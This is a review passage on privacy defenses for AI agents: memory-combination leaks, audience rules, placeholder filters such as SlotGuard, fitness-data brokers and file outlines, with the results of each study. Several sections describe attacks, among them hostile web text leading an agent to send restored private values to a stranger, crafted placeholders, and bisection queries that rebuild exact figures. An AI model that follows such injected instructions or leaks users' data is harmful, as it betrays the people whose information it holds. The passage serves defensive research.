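### Harmless memories that combine

Labels on single memories can miss a secret that is revealed only when the memories are combined. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In one session, a user asks her agent to note the date of an appointment. In another, she mentions the code she booked it under. In a third, the agent reads a public directory that lists the code as a counseling program at a named clinic. Together, the three sessions reveal where and when she will get counseling, which no single session does. Later, she asks for a packing list for her next appointment.

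Their benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 invented cases like this one. Six memory systems each stored the sessions in order and retrieved up to five items for an everyday task. The model, Qwen3.5 9B, had instructions not to volunteer private facts. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three answers stated the complete secret and linked it to the right person. That happened in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when the model received the full history instead.

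Unlike *CIMemories* and *CI-Work*, MemJoin measured exposure as well as leakage. It checked whether the text the model received contained the service, the place and the date. With A-Mem and MemGPT, the text contained all three in every trial, although the model stated the whole secret in only 13.9% and 11.1% of trials, respectively. With LangMem, the text contained all three in 60.2% of trials.

A provider can make the connection more easily than the person who receives one answer, because it has all the pieces that reached the model, including the ones the answer left out. If it stores requests for 30 days, it could connect the date sent on Monday with the code sent a week later. An agent that checks each request separately would miss this, so short retention protects against this risk in a way that careful retrieval can't.

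Yang and colleagues also replaced the names and codes that linked one record to another. In 207 cases where the service, place and date remained visible, disclosures fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT. The replacement would probably help less against a provider, because the provider knows that all the records came from the same account.

### Checking the audience before the model reads

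Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule that decides which memories may enter the context before the program calls the model. Each memory carries a list of the people who were present when the agent recorded it. The program adds it to the context only if everyone in the current conversation is on that list:

$$V(C) \subseteq \mathrm{Aud}(m)$$

Here $V(C)$ is the set of people in the current conversation $C$, and $\mathrm{Aud}(m)$ is the audience of memory $m$. Suppose the sister told the agent's owner about her biopsy in a private chat. The agent may use that memory when the two of them talk again, but not in a family group that includes their brother. If the program can't determine who is present, it uses only public memories.

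Liu checked the assembled context, so the test measures what reaches the model. No forbidden memory got through in 79 invented scenarios, as expected from a rule that excludes them. In a more informative follow-up, reported in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Liu (2026) generated 10,000 histories of conversations among several people. Ordinary retrieval put forbidden memories into 82% of its contexts, while the rule put them into none. Among the top five results, the rule also found 30 percentage points more of the relevant memories that the people present were entitled to, because forbidden ones no longer took up places.

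In both papers, the audience consists of the participants in a conversation, who may be people or other agents, but not the company that runs the model. When the user is alone with her agent, as in the lease example, the rule allows all six memories, so the provider receives the ones about the divorce and the biopsy.

Adding the provider to the audience requires deciding when it counts as present. If it counts as present whenever its model takes part in a conversation, it belongs to the audience of nearly every memory, and the rule blocks almost nothing. If it never counts as present, the agent can't send it any private memory, not even the date the lease ends, unless the user grants access one memory at a time. Liu's follow-up allows such grants, but they don't depend on the purpose. If the user released a memory of her divorce for a letter to her lawyer, the agent could also send it to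 the provider when drafting a letter to her landlord.

A workable version would probably test the provider separately from the people, and for each purpose:

$$V(C) \subseteq \mathrm{Aud}(m) \;\wedge\; p \in \mathrm{Clear}(m, \text{provider})$$

The second condition means that the user has cleared memory $m$ for this provider and for purpose $p$. Two features of Liu's design would work well here. The program repeats its check for every call, including a retry with a different model, so permissions for one company wouldn't apply to another. When the agent merges several memories into an inseparable summary, only recipients cleared for all of those memories may receive it. A summary of the lease and the divorce would therefore stay on the laptop.

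### Which memories users want in an answer

An agent might instead learn which memories its user likes to see it use. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on nine memories from the person's own profile, and the other drew on none. When the model was told to use memories where appropriate, people preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and the rest were ties. When it was told to personalize as much as possible, the answer without memories won by 49.3% to 34.6%.

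Whether people preferred answers that used memories also depended on the model. They tended to prefer them with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers picked pairs in which memory changed the answer a lot, so the figures don't describe everyday questions. When ten people repeated some of their judgments three days later, only 68% of the choices stayed on the same side.

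Automatic judges chose answers with memories much more often than the participants did. On the pairs where people had a clear preference, one judge chose the answer with memories 67.2% of the time, compared with 45.0% for people. A developer who tunes an agent with such a judge will probably make it use more personal information than its users want.

The researchers trained a model that predicted these clear preferences correctly 72.8% of the time. They warn that "predicted preference should not be interpreted as consent" to collecting, keeping or disclosing personal information. A person may like an answer that took her illness into account and still object to the company having a record of it. The participants also saw only the finished answers, and they had been told to leave sensitive information out of their profiles. Their choices are evidence about necessity because they show whether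 memory improved an answer, but the participants were not asked who should receive the memories.

### What leaving memories out costs

MemJoin supports the obvious objection that an assistant without memory is a poor one. With no history, the model refused all or part of the task in 53.1% of its answers, compared with 3.9% with the full history. Its average helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 3, was 0.94 with no history and 1.83 with the full history.

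But a few retrieved memories recovered most of the loss. With at most five items, helpfulness was between 1.68 and 1.82, depending on the memory system. Cutting further, to only the first item that A-Mem retrieved, eliminated disclosures but reduced the share of cases in which the model completed its task from 20.1% to 13.2%. Masking personal values in the memories also eliminated disclosures, but reduced completion to 5.2%. Filtering the finished answers seemed to avoid this tradeoff, since it stopped the disclosures and completion rose, but it does not reduce exposure.

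How the program divides its notes also affects how much is lost by withholding them. *SAFE-Mem* cites a finding that withholding whole records can reduce authorized use by up to 40 percentage points. If one note contained both the end of the lease and the divorce, the agent would have to send both facts or neither. Keeping one fact per note avoids much of this loss and requires no extra work once the agent writes its memories that way.

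None of these studies counted how often users had to repeat themselves, which may be the drawback they would notice most. Users should have to do this less with a local agent than with an agent that has no memory, because the notes are still on the laptop and the program can look up what the model requests. The user has to step in only if the note isn't cleared for that purpose.

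## Replacing private details in files and tool outputs

A user can't label a command's output in advance the way she can label her memory notes, so the agent needs a filter that processes text from files and tools as it passes. Several research systems run such a filter on the user's device, between the agent program and the network. The filter replaces each private value with a placeholder before a request leaves the device, and records which value each placeholder stands for. When a tool needs the real value, the filter restores it.

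### A file name on its way out and back

Xia and Park, who built the filter SlotGuard, give the example of the file `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf`. Anyone who sees the filename could guess that Bob is about to lose his job. Suppose Alice asks her agent to copy the PDF in her legal folder to an archive folder.

1. A tool lists the folder and returns the full path. Before the agent program adds this output to the context, SlotGuard scans it. Fixed rules recognize the home folder and the project folder. A name like "layoff_bob" may fit no rule, so an optional small language model on the laptop can also propose text to hide. SlotGuard accepts a proposal only if that exact text appears in the output and has a permitted type.
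2. SlotGuard rewrites the path as `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf` and stores the real values in its table.
3. The remote model receives the rewritten path. It can still see that there is a PDF in a folder called "legal", which is enough to write the copy command, so it returns a command containing the placeholders.
4. SlotGuard checks that both placeholders are in its table, have the right type and lead to a location the agent may use. It then puts the real path into the command, and the laptop copies the file.
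5. The tool's confirmation contains the real path again, so SlotGuard rewrites it before the next request.

The provider learns that a legal folder contains a sensitive PDF, but the path no longer includes Alice's name, her company or the hint about Bob. If the task had required reading the file, its text would have gone through the same steps, with many more details to find.

The numbered placeholders are a simplification for readers. SlotGuard computes the identifier for a value $v$ as

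$$u_s(v) = \mathrm{HMAC}_{k_s}\big(\tau(v) \parallel v\big)$$

Here $\tau(v)$ is the value's type, such as a path or an email address, and $\parallel$ joins the two. HMAC is a standard function that turns a text and a secret key into a code. The key $k_s$ stays on the laptop and changes with every session. Within a session, the same file gets the same code, so the model can match mentions of that file across tool outputs. The key also prevents the provider from testing guesses. With an ordinary unkeyed hash function, the provider could compute the codes for "layoff_bob" and thousands of other likely names and look for a match.

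Restoration works only if the model copies a placeholder exactly. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a similar filter that leaves a placeholder unresolved if the model has altered or invented it, since a guess could insert the wrong private value. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) marks its placeholders with rare bracket characters so that they aren't mistaken for text the user typed.

Restoring the real values can also leak them. If hostile text on a web page gets the model to put a placeholder into a message to a stranger, the filter might fill in the real value. SlotGuard rejected all 64 invalid placeholders that Xia and Park crafted to fool it. In a separate set of 24 difficult inputs, it missed one, the path of a private key for the computer's administrator account. Xia and Park warn that SlotGuard can't stop hostile instructions from making an agent send data out.

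### Realistic substitutes for passwords and keys

SlotGuard treats credentials differently. It would replace the access key found in the output of "ps" with a random key in the same format, for example with the same length and opening characters. A label such as API_KEY could lead the model to treat the key as missing, or break the syntax of the command around it. If the model uses the fake key in a command, SlotGuard swaps in the real one when the command runs. The random characters reveal nothing about the real key, but the format may still show what kind of key it is.

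*SurrogateShield* (2026) also replaces personal information with realistic substitutes and restores the originals on the user's device. Realistic substitutes are riskier when the model has to reason with the value. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person with a bank balance of $1,234 who has to pay $1,000 in rent. If the filter changes these amounts to $1,500 and $980, the model may do the subtraction itself and answer $520. The laptop can't correct that answer, because 520 isn't in its table. If the filter uses the labels BALANCE and RENT instead, the model has to request the subtraction from a tool on the laptop, which has the real amounts and returns $234. Credentials avoid this problem because the model only needs to copy them.

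### Why generic redaction broke the tasks

To test what reaches the provider, Xia and Park generated 30 sessions containing 9,229 file paths and marked 20,814 characters as sensitive. SlotGuard removed all the sensitive characters, and 93.6% of the rewritten paths kept their file extension. In another 200 sessions, they planted 852 credentials, and none reached the provider with SlotGuard in use. Replacing credentials with labels alone, or with realistic substitutes alone, left 200 of them (23.5%) recoverable, the same number as appeared in pieces. SlotGuard caught the pieces because it also keeps a record that links each protected value to fragments and variants found elsewhere in the session.

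They then gave four models 200 tasks, with the text in its original form or after one of three filters:

| Model | Original text | Generic redaction | Restorable labels | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

Generic redaction replaces every file path with the same word, such as PATH. If a folder contains ten files, the model can't indicate which one to copy, and the laptop can't turn PATH back into a file name. This filter was bound to fail at most of these tasks, so it is a weak baseline.

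The restorable labels are a fairer comparison. Xia and Park modeled them on VibeGuard, an open-source tool that gives each value a category and a code. The laptop can turn these labels back into the originals, but they hide the folder and the file type, and a model may mistake them for missing values. A 12-task test with a small local model also showed that preserving this structure matters. Two thirds of the model's responses were ready to run with the full version of SlotGuard, but none were ready when SlotGuard stopped preserving the ends of paths.

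Redaction did much less damage in the search for the least revealing prompt, where GPT-5 could answer without most private details. Those answers went to a person or to a program that only had to fill in a name, whereas an agent's output goes to a tool that needs the exact file.

These results all come from synthetic or replayed data. The replay test used 160 items derived from TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace for testing agents. SlotGuard scored between 87.5% and 95.0%, but the items tested only whether the model picked the right file, not whether it finished the job. Xia and Park also planted or marked the sensitive values themselves, so the zeros show that SlotGuard handles the kinds of values its designers anticipated, which may be a small part of what a real laptop contains.

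### Retrieved memories

*Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* applies the same cycle to retrieved memories. In its main test, an agent answers questions about de-identified hospital records. The agent retrieves four old examples, the remote model uses them to write a new query, and a trusted machine runs it. The old examples contain patient numbers that the new question doesn't need. The filter can replace a whole field or only the private part of it. If it replaces only the patient number, the model still sees that the example looks up a patient and can write a similar query.

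| Method | Trials that exposed a protected value | Correct answers, DeepSeek | Correct answers, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace whole fields | at most 0.3% | 52.3% | 6.2% |
| Replace only the private part | at most 1.0% | 84.2% | 76.8% |

Without protection, 78.5% of trials exposed a protected value. When the original values were not restored, DeepSeek's score with the narrower replacement fell from 84.2% to 4.8%, because the queries contained placeholders that the database could not look up.

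In a second test, which used memories of online shopping, narrow replacement exposed protected search terms in 7.1% of trials with DeepSeek and 12.0% with MiniMax, compared with 0.7% when whole fields were replaced. A filter that removes only the private words has to find exactly those words, and it also has to check tool outputs. One-way masking, which did not rewrite tool outputs, exposed values in up to 22.7% of trials because the search tool's results brought hidden terms back into the context.

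### Keeping, masking or removing items on a screen

A placeholder is unnecessary if the model doesn't need anything in that position. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MINIM*, consider agents that operate apps through a structured description of the screen, which lists its buttons, headings and text. Suppose a user asks for a reply to an email while a notification on the same screen shows a login code. A small model on her device scores every item from 0 to 10 for sensitivity, $\hat{s}$, and for necessity to the task, $\hat{n}$. A fixed rule then decides what to do with it:

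$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{remove} & \text{if } \hat{n} < 1 \\ \text{mask} & \text{if } \hat{n} \geq 1 \text{ and } \hat{s} \geq 5 \\ \text{keep} & \text{if } \hat{n} \geq 1 \text{ and } \hat{s} < 5 \end{cases}$$

MINIM calls the middle option "abstract", but in the tests it meant covering the value with a standard mask and leaving the field in place. The login code is unnecessary for the reply, so the rule removes it. A rule like this should remove the mention of the father's heart attack from the heart clinic's letter, mask the reference number and keep the deadline.

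Yu and colleagues tested MINIM on 662 combinations of a screen and a task. It kept or masked only about 12% of the items, but these included 94.9% of the items the task needed and 99.3% of the needed buttons and input fields. Exposure of unneeded sensitive text fell to 10.1% of the full screen's level. When general-purpose models assigned the scores instead, exposure was between 19.4% and 31.2% of that level, and the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, did worst.

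Masking sensitive items instead of removing them helped the agent keep working. When the researchers removed the items that MINIM would have masked, the share of needed buttons and fields still available fell to 96.5%. An agent can't fill in a login field it can't see. The test is less informative about how much masking improves privacy, because its exposure measure ignores sensitive text that the task needs. Sending every masked item in full raised measured exposure only from 10.10% to 10.14%. These measures count items on a screen, not finished tasks.

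### EdgeClaw's three levels

OpenBMB's *EdgeClaw* (2026) is an open-source agent built on OpenClaw that people can install today. Its developers include groups at Tsinghua University and Renmin University of China. EdgeClaw sorts messages, tool calls and tool outputs into three levels:

| Level | OpenBMB's examples | What EdgeClaw does |
|---|---|---|
| S1, safe | a request for a poem | sends the text to the remote model |
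| S2, sensitive | addresses, phone numbers, emails | replaces the details with labels, then sends the text |
| S3, private | pay slips, passwords, access keys | gives the text to a local model and puts only a marker in the remote model's history |

In the payday errand, the pay slip should therefore stay on the laptop, where a local model would look up the date. EdgeClaw also keeps two versions of the memory file, a complete one for the local model and a redacted one for the remote model.

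OpenBMB states its main guarantee as a theorem:

$$\forall x:\ \mathrm{Detect}(x) = S_3 \Rightarrow x \notin \mathrm{Cloud}(x)$$

EdgeClaw's guarantee is that the cloud never receives anything EdgeClaw has classified as private. The guarantee doesn't cover a pay slip that EdgeClaw has wrongly classified as safe. In OpenBMB's sample settings, both fixed rules and a local language model check what the user types, but only the rules check tool outputs. The sample rules look for things like passwords, access keys and database addresses, which an ordinary pay slip doesn't contain. A user who copied these settings would have the weaker check on tool outputs, the text most likely to include the contents of files.

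OpenBMB reports that EdgeClaw cut model costs by 58% in one test, but gives no results for its privacy levels. The available evidence comes from *MaskClaw* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which compared EdgeClaw's router with the researchers' own system on 832 reconstructed screens. The router sent 15.9% of the screens unaltered, masked 46.0% and kept 38.1% on the device. Its decisions matched the researchers' labels in 40.1% of cases, while always masking would have matched them in 52.6%.

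That comparison is somewhat unfair to EdgeClaw. The labels were allow, mask and ask the user, and the researchers counted keeping a screen on the device as asking. They report a "leak" rate of 55.2% for the 438 screens that required masking, but this includes screens that never left the device. The router sent only 132 screens unaltered, so at most about 30% of those 438 can have reached the remote model unmasked.

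### Details the filter misses

If a filter misses a detail, the provider receives it in plain text. Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens in simulated customer service tasks for an airline and a shop. Under their strictest privacy policy, a filter based on fixed patterns and standard name detection missed about half of the private details. Their system, PAAC, uses a small local model to find the details and ordinary code to replace them. It missed about 16% under that policy, and 5.6% when it only had to hide standard identifiers such as names, email addresses and dates.

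Even a 5.6% miss rate is high for a long document. If misses were independent, a pay slip with 20 private details would have a 68% chance of exposing at least one. The true rates may also be higher, because three language models listed the details to look for, and the measured rates exclude any detail all three overlooked. Hiding more details also made the tasks harder. In the shop tasks, PAAC's success rate fell from 89.8% with no filtering to 58.5% under the strictest policy.

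The best approach so far combines fixed rules with a local model. In a test on 30 file names, SlotGuard's rules found 40% of the sensitive ones. Adding a small local model raised this to 100%, though about one in six of the flagged names was harmless. The model took about 0.7 seconds, while rewriting a typical turn by rules alone took 14 microseconds.

Smaller detectors sometimes work better. In *RedactionBench* (2026), small language models tuned for redaction did worse than even smaller programs designed to label words in a text.

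### Identity and links between requests

A person can still be recognizable after a filter replaces every name. A message about "the only accountant in the Leeds office" identifies that person to anyone who can look up the staff. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) found that AI agents can identify people by combining weak clues with other sources. *AgentDoxx* (2026), which studies agents that also search the web, points out that standard anonymization misses such indirect clues.

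Xia and Park did not test whether a determined attacker could reconstruct what SlotGuard hides. An agent's session would give an attacker far more text than the single messages used in the search for the least revealing prompt. Removing clues the task doesn't need, as MINIM does, seems the most promising defense, but *From Weak Cues* reports that safeguards against identification can make agents worse at legitimate tasks.

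The provider usually knows who the user is from her account, so placeholders do more to protect other people, such as Bob, and specific values, such as keys and account numbers.

They also show the provider when two pieces of text concern the same thing. SlotGuard uses a new key for each session so that the provider can't match Monday's codes with Friday's, but the account and the surrounding text may connect them anyway. The new keys help most if someone obtains the records without the account names.

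Long-term memory, however, is a reason to keep placeholders the same across sessions. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stores the link between a value and its placeholder so that a memory system on remote servers can connect what it learns over time. Performance fell by at most 1.6% across several memory systems, but the provider could build up a history of a user's sister under a lasting placeholder. A local-first agent has less reason to accept this, because it can make those connections on the laptop. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that MINIM treats each step separately and doesn't account for what a provider accumulates over many steps. Short retention is the better protection here, as it is for memories that reveal more when combined.

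### When the private detail is the point

Suppose the user asks whether her diagnosis should change her plans for a mountain hike. If the filter replaces the diagnosis with DIAGNOSIS_1, the model can't give useful advice. Yuan and colleagues found the same problem in travel planning. The remote model had no tools for maps or flights, and it couldn't use what it had learned about the places in training because their names were hidden.

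Some tasks that seem to require a private detail can be done without sending it. In the apartment example, the model needed the user's exact pay because it did the arithmetic itself. With a calculator on the laptop, it could have the laptop compute 30% of PAY instead. On a set of school math problems, PAAC answered 99.3% correctly while only 13.4% of the numbers reached the remote model. This works for calculations, but advice on a diagnosis depends on knowing what the diagnosis is. *PlanTwin* (2026) gives the remote model only an abstract description of the user's files, so it has the same problem if the description leaves out the diagnosis.

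A good enough local model can answer without sending the diagnosis anywhere. *AgBench* (2026) found that local agents reduce exposure most when they can finish a task before involving a remote one. If the remote agent directs the work, it may need the files and the results. *Empowering Edge Agents* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) tested several ways of dividing 128 tasks between a local and a remote model. Partial help from the remote model led to better results than using the local model alone, and exposed much less than using the remote model alone. With stronger local models, the arrangements performed more alike but still differed substantially in exposure. A developer with a capable local model can therefore pick an arrangement that exposes less without giving up much performance.

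If the local model can't give reliable advice, the user has to send the diagnosis or go without the remote model's help. The filter can still remove the clinic's name, the reference number and her father's history. Whether to send the diagnosis depends on the provider's terms.

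## Sending computed answers or abstract plans instead of raw records

A filter that swaps private details for placeholders still sends the provider the rest of the record. For some tasks, the agent can keep the whole record on the user's device and send only a result calculated from it, or an outline of the files and what the agent can do with them. A user who asks how she slept last night needs only one figure or comparison.

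### A question about last night's sleep

AskWearables, the broker that Kodathala and colleagues built for fitness-tracker data, works this way. Suppose a user asks her agent, "Did I sleep less than usual last night?" The sleep figures below are invented.

1. The agent passes the question to the broker. A language model called the planner receives the question, the date, her time zone and a catalog of measurements, but none of her records. It turns the question into a structured query, which here asks for sleep duration, last night, compared with her baseline. The planner can choose from eight operations, such as totals, trends and comparisons, and it refuses questions that fit none of them.
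2. Ordinary code, called the gate, checks the query against a grant. This is a permission that she gave earlier to this one agent for one purpose, such as sleep coaching. The grant limits which measurements the agent may ask about, how far back it may go and how much detail it may get.
3. The gate picks the coarsest level of detail that can answer this kind of query.
4. Tested code reads her records and calculates the answer. Her usual range is the middle half of her last 28 valid nights, here from 400 to 455 minutes. Last night she slept 340 minutes.
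5. The agent's model receives a short packet stating that her sleep was moderately below her usual range, along with any warnings about missing data.

The word "moderately" comes from a fixed formula. With $x$ for last night's sleep and $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ for the ends of her usual range, the distance below the range is

$$\frac{Q_1 - x}{Q_3 - Q_1} = \frac{400 - 340}{455 - 400} \approx 1.09$$

The broker labels a distance of up to 0.5 "slight", up to 1.5 "moderate", and anything greater "far". The model never receives the 340 minutes or any other night's figure.

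A differently worded question would release a different amount:

| Level | What the model receives | Question about last night | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, flag | whether a condition was met | Did I sleep under six hours? | yes |
| 1, bucket | direction and rough size | Did I sleep less than usual? | moderately below usual |
| 2, values | numbers with units | How long did I sleep? | 5 hours 40 minutes |
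| 3, raw | every sample and session detail | none of the eight operations needs this level | |

The grant can lower the level of detail further. It can limit a scheduling assistant to buckets, so if the assistant asks how long she slept, the broker returns "below usual" without a number. The assistant can't get more detail by stating a different purpose in its request, because she fixed the purpose when she made the grant.

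In this design, the broker holds the user's records and the planner receives her questions, so she has to trust whoever operates the broker and the company that hosts the planner. A local-first agent would need to run both on her own device. The gate and the calculations are ordinary code, but the planner in the study was Llama 3.3 70B, which is too large for most laptops. In a development test, it chose the right operation and measurement for 76% of the questions the broker could answer directly, compared with 40% to 66% for three smaller models.

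### Nine models and 100 questions

Kodathala and colleagues invented ten people with 45 days of data each and wrote ten questions per person. Nine models answered all 100 questions using three methods: the person's whole record in the prompt, tools that fetched any data the model requested, and the broker. A separate set of 300 runs per method tested privacy.

| | Whole record | Unrestricted tools | AskWearables |
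|---|---|---|---|
| Health data received per question (median characters) | 11,630 | 666 | 934 |
| Correct answers | 83% | 82% | 97% |
| Privacy runs with a leak | 55.0% | 23.7% | 0.3% |

Sending the whole record exposed 12.5 times as much health data to the model as using the broker did. That ratio depends on exporting all 45 days every time. The unrestricted tools sent even less than the broker, because models usually fetched one measurement over a short period. But with those tools, a model that misjudges the task or follows hostile instructions can fetch anything in the record, including workout notes.

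Accuracy was 14 points higher than with the whole record, with a 95% interval of 10 to 18. The gain was 11 points without the cases where models used up their output limit while working through the long record. It fell to about 7 when Kodathala and colleagues also removed a question about trends, for which the answer key matched the broker's own rule.

Weaker models gained the most. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 63% to 98% correct answers, while GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 got at least 96% right with every method. In one typical mistake, a person's phone and watch had both counted the same steps, and gpt-oss-120b, given the whole record, added the two counts and answered 11,405 instead of 7,409. The broker avoids this because its code uses data from only one device per day.

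In one of the privacy tests, the user asks for a message to her manager that moves a meeting and uses her sleep data to explain why. A draft with sleep figures counted as a leak, since the assistant's role was only scheduling. The broker's single leak in 300 runs came when gpt-oss-20b made up a figure and wrote that the user had slept "about 5 hours". The grants withheld every figure that the tests counted, so a model could leak one only by inventing it. The result confirms that the gate works as designed, but it doesn't show how well people would choose their own grants. The three strongest models leaked in at most one of 20 runs with any method, so for their users the broker's main benefit is that the provider receives less.

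All three authors work for Sports Vision AI, a sports technology company, and the same team wrote the broker, the questions and the scoring rules. They settled the rules before the final runs and published their code. The broker did worse on questions that other people had written.

### When the coarsest answer is too coarse

Those questions came from PHIA, a public benchmark for health agents that use fitness-tracker data. On 120 questions that the broker's operations covered, models answered 50% correctly through the broker and 56% when given the whole record. Some of the strongest models lost the most accuracy with the broker. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 65% to 45%, and Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 67% to 52%.

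The most common cause was the release rule. Many questions were about the number of days on which something had happened, such as sleeping under six hours. The code counted the days, but the gate treated the question as a yes-or-no condition and released only a flag. Kodathala and colleagues conclude that such an answer is "not minimal, only unhelpful". The level of detail has to match the question, and a rule based only on the type of calculation will sometimes withhold the answer.

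They then changed the broker in two steps and tested it on new PHIA questions with six open-weight models. When they scored the questions as worded, the models got 55% right with either the broker or the whole record. By the benchmark's own answer key, the models got 40% right with the broker and 47% with the whole record. Some of the key's answers are odd. For example, it counts "the last 7 days" as eight days.

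On another 60 questions outside the broker's operations, models replied that they couldn't answer in 84% of runs with the broker and 48% with the whole record. This comparison overstates the broker's advantage, because the record contained enough data to answer 26 of the 60, including questions about medians.

The broker also adds a delay, which raised GPT-6.2 Astra's time per question from 3.0 seconds to 6.5. But some slower models became faster because they had much less text to process. Gemma 4 26B, for example, went from 27.7 seconds to 10.8.

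Several small answers can also reveal an exact figure when combined. An agent that receives only flags could ask whether the user slept under six hours, then under five and a half, and keep halving the range. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, and twelve hours contain only 720 minutes, so ten flags are enough to find the sleep time to the minute. The broker can limit how many packets an agent receives per day, but the study didn't use this limit or test such an attack. A simple limit on packets also counts a flag the same as a week of nightly figures.

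### An outline of the files

Fixed calculations work for tables of numbers but not for a folder of contracts. *PlanTwin* describes a system for files, in which a remote model plans the work from an outline and programs on the user's device carry it out. Suppose the user's landlord has sent a new lease and she wants to know how it differs from the old one. The system converts each file in four stages:

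1. **Extraction.** Fixed rules, optionally with a small local model, work out what kind of file it is and what the agent could do with it.
2. **Redaction.** The program removes names, addresses, file paths, passwords and similar details.
3. **Generalization.** It replaces exact values with broad ones, so a file date becomes "recent" and a size becomes "medium".
4. **Schema projection.** It puts what remains into a fixed form that has no room for free text.

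The result is a graph in which each file is an object with a neutral name, such as "artifact_17", and links show which objects resemble, depend on or conflict with one another. The remote model receives the graph and a list of operations the laptop offers. It might reply with a plan to extract the terms of both leases and compare them. A gatekeeper program on the laptop checks each step, runs it on the real files and cleans the output before any of it goes back to the model.

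The provider doesn't learn the rent, the address or the landlord's name. But the laptop now has to read and compare two leases, which was the difficult part of the errand. The remote model only suggested comparing them. An outline is more useful for jobs with many steps and files, such as finding which part of a program causes a fault. Very broad operations leave nearly all the work to the laptop, while operations as fine as reading one line of a file let the remote model gradually recover the contents.

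*PlanTwin* tested the system on 60 invented tasks in ten fields, most of them technical, with four remote models. The score, which is at best 1, combines the share of expected operations that a plan included and the share of the plan's operations that belonged there.

| Remote model | Full files | Text after standard redaction | PlanTwin's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.843 | 0.887 | 0.808 |
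| GLM 5 | 0.834 | 0.855 | 0.810 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 | 0.861 | 0.689 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.802 | 0.788 | 0.792 |

None of the sensitive items the researchers had placed in the files reached a remote model through the outline. Standard redaction let 16.5% of them through, and 88% in the coding tasks, where it missed passwords written into the code.

Three of the four models planned almost as well from the outline as from the full files. Three also did better with redacted text than with the original, even though the original contained more information, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little. Hand-written keyword rules scored 0.653 without a remote model. The remote models improved on these rules, but by less than they improved on the best small local model, which scored 0.567. The study scored only the plans and did not measure whether a laptop could then do each step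 well.

### A disclosure budget for each file

A description can identify a file even if it omits the file's name. In another experiment, an attacker tried to match an outline to the right file from a list of 15. The attacker succeeded in 33.5% of attempts when given only the kind of file, 78.6% when also given its role, such as "payment service", and 94.1% when given all the disclosed fields.

PlanTwin therefore gives every file a disclosure budget that lasts across requests. Each field has a cost $w_f$, and the running total for file $o$ after $T$ turns is

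$$B(o) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t(o), \qquad \Delta_t(o) = \sum_{f\ \text{new in turn}\ t} w_f$$

The gatekeeper blocks any release that would take $B(o)$ above the file's limit $\tau(o)$. Sending the same field again costs nothing. For the new lease, the default costs might add up like this:

| Field | Value | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | document | 0.5 |
| Role | rental contract | 2 |
| Sensitivity | restricted | 1 |
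| Freshness | recent | 0.5 |
| Contains | dates, constraints | 2 |
| Usable for | compare, extract constraints | 1 |

The total is 7. A link showing that this lease resembles the old one would add 3, because relationships between files are especially revealing. That would exceed the limit of 8, so the gatekeeper would send the description and withhold the link.

Cutting the limits to a quarter of their default lowered the plan score from 0.80 to 0.51, while cutting them to three quarters did not lower it. When a single budget had to cover 58 tasks, the files used it up, but the average score fell only from 0.773 to 0.767. The researchers ran the matching attack only without a budget, so the result shows why one might be needed but not how much protection it gives.

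The paper expresses the protection it aims for as an anonymity formula:

$$\Pr[\text{the attacker picks the right file}] \leq \frac{1}{k} + \delta$$

Here $k$ is the number of files that look the same in the fields disclosed so far, and $\delta$ allows for what the attacker knows from elsewhere. If ten files all look like recent, restricted rental contracts, an attacker should have little more than a one in ten chance of picking the right one. The formula covers only the risk of identifying which file an outline describes. The provider may still infer other things from the outline itself, such as that the user is about to sign a lease.

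The formula's limit also depends on several assumptions. There must be at least $k$ lookalikes, but most people have only one new lease, in which case the formula gives no guarantee. The lookalikes must be equally likely at the start, and outside knowledge must not favor one over another by more than a fixed factor. If that factor is four, the limit for ten lookalikes rises from 10% to 31%. A provider that remembers last week's conversation about the lease may know much more than that factor allows.

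The budget is supposed to keep the number of lookalikes from shrinking too far. According to the paper's theorem, a limit of $\tau$ leaves at least a fraction $e^{-\tau}$ of the original group. A limit of 8 guarantees only that about one file in 3,000 remains, which is weak protection for an ordinary laptop even if the theorem holds.

The theorem also requires each field to use at least the natural logarithm of its number of possible values from the budget. There are six kinds of file, so if all six are present, that field should use about 1.8, not 0.5. The proof further assumes that files divide evenly among the values. If 99 files are documents and one is a password store, revealing that one file's kind narrows the group from 100 to one. *PlanTwin* rightly presents the budget as a practical rule, not a full guarantee.

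### Hiding what the task is about

The outline of the two leases still shows the provider what the user is doing. In *Ask Without Telling*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a request reveals after a filter removes its private values. For 100 tasks, such as budgeting, coding and logic puzzles, they asked the remote model to name the setting and the operation. Its first guess was right 93% to 99% of the time.

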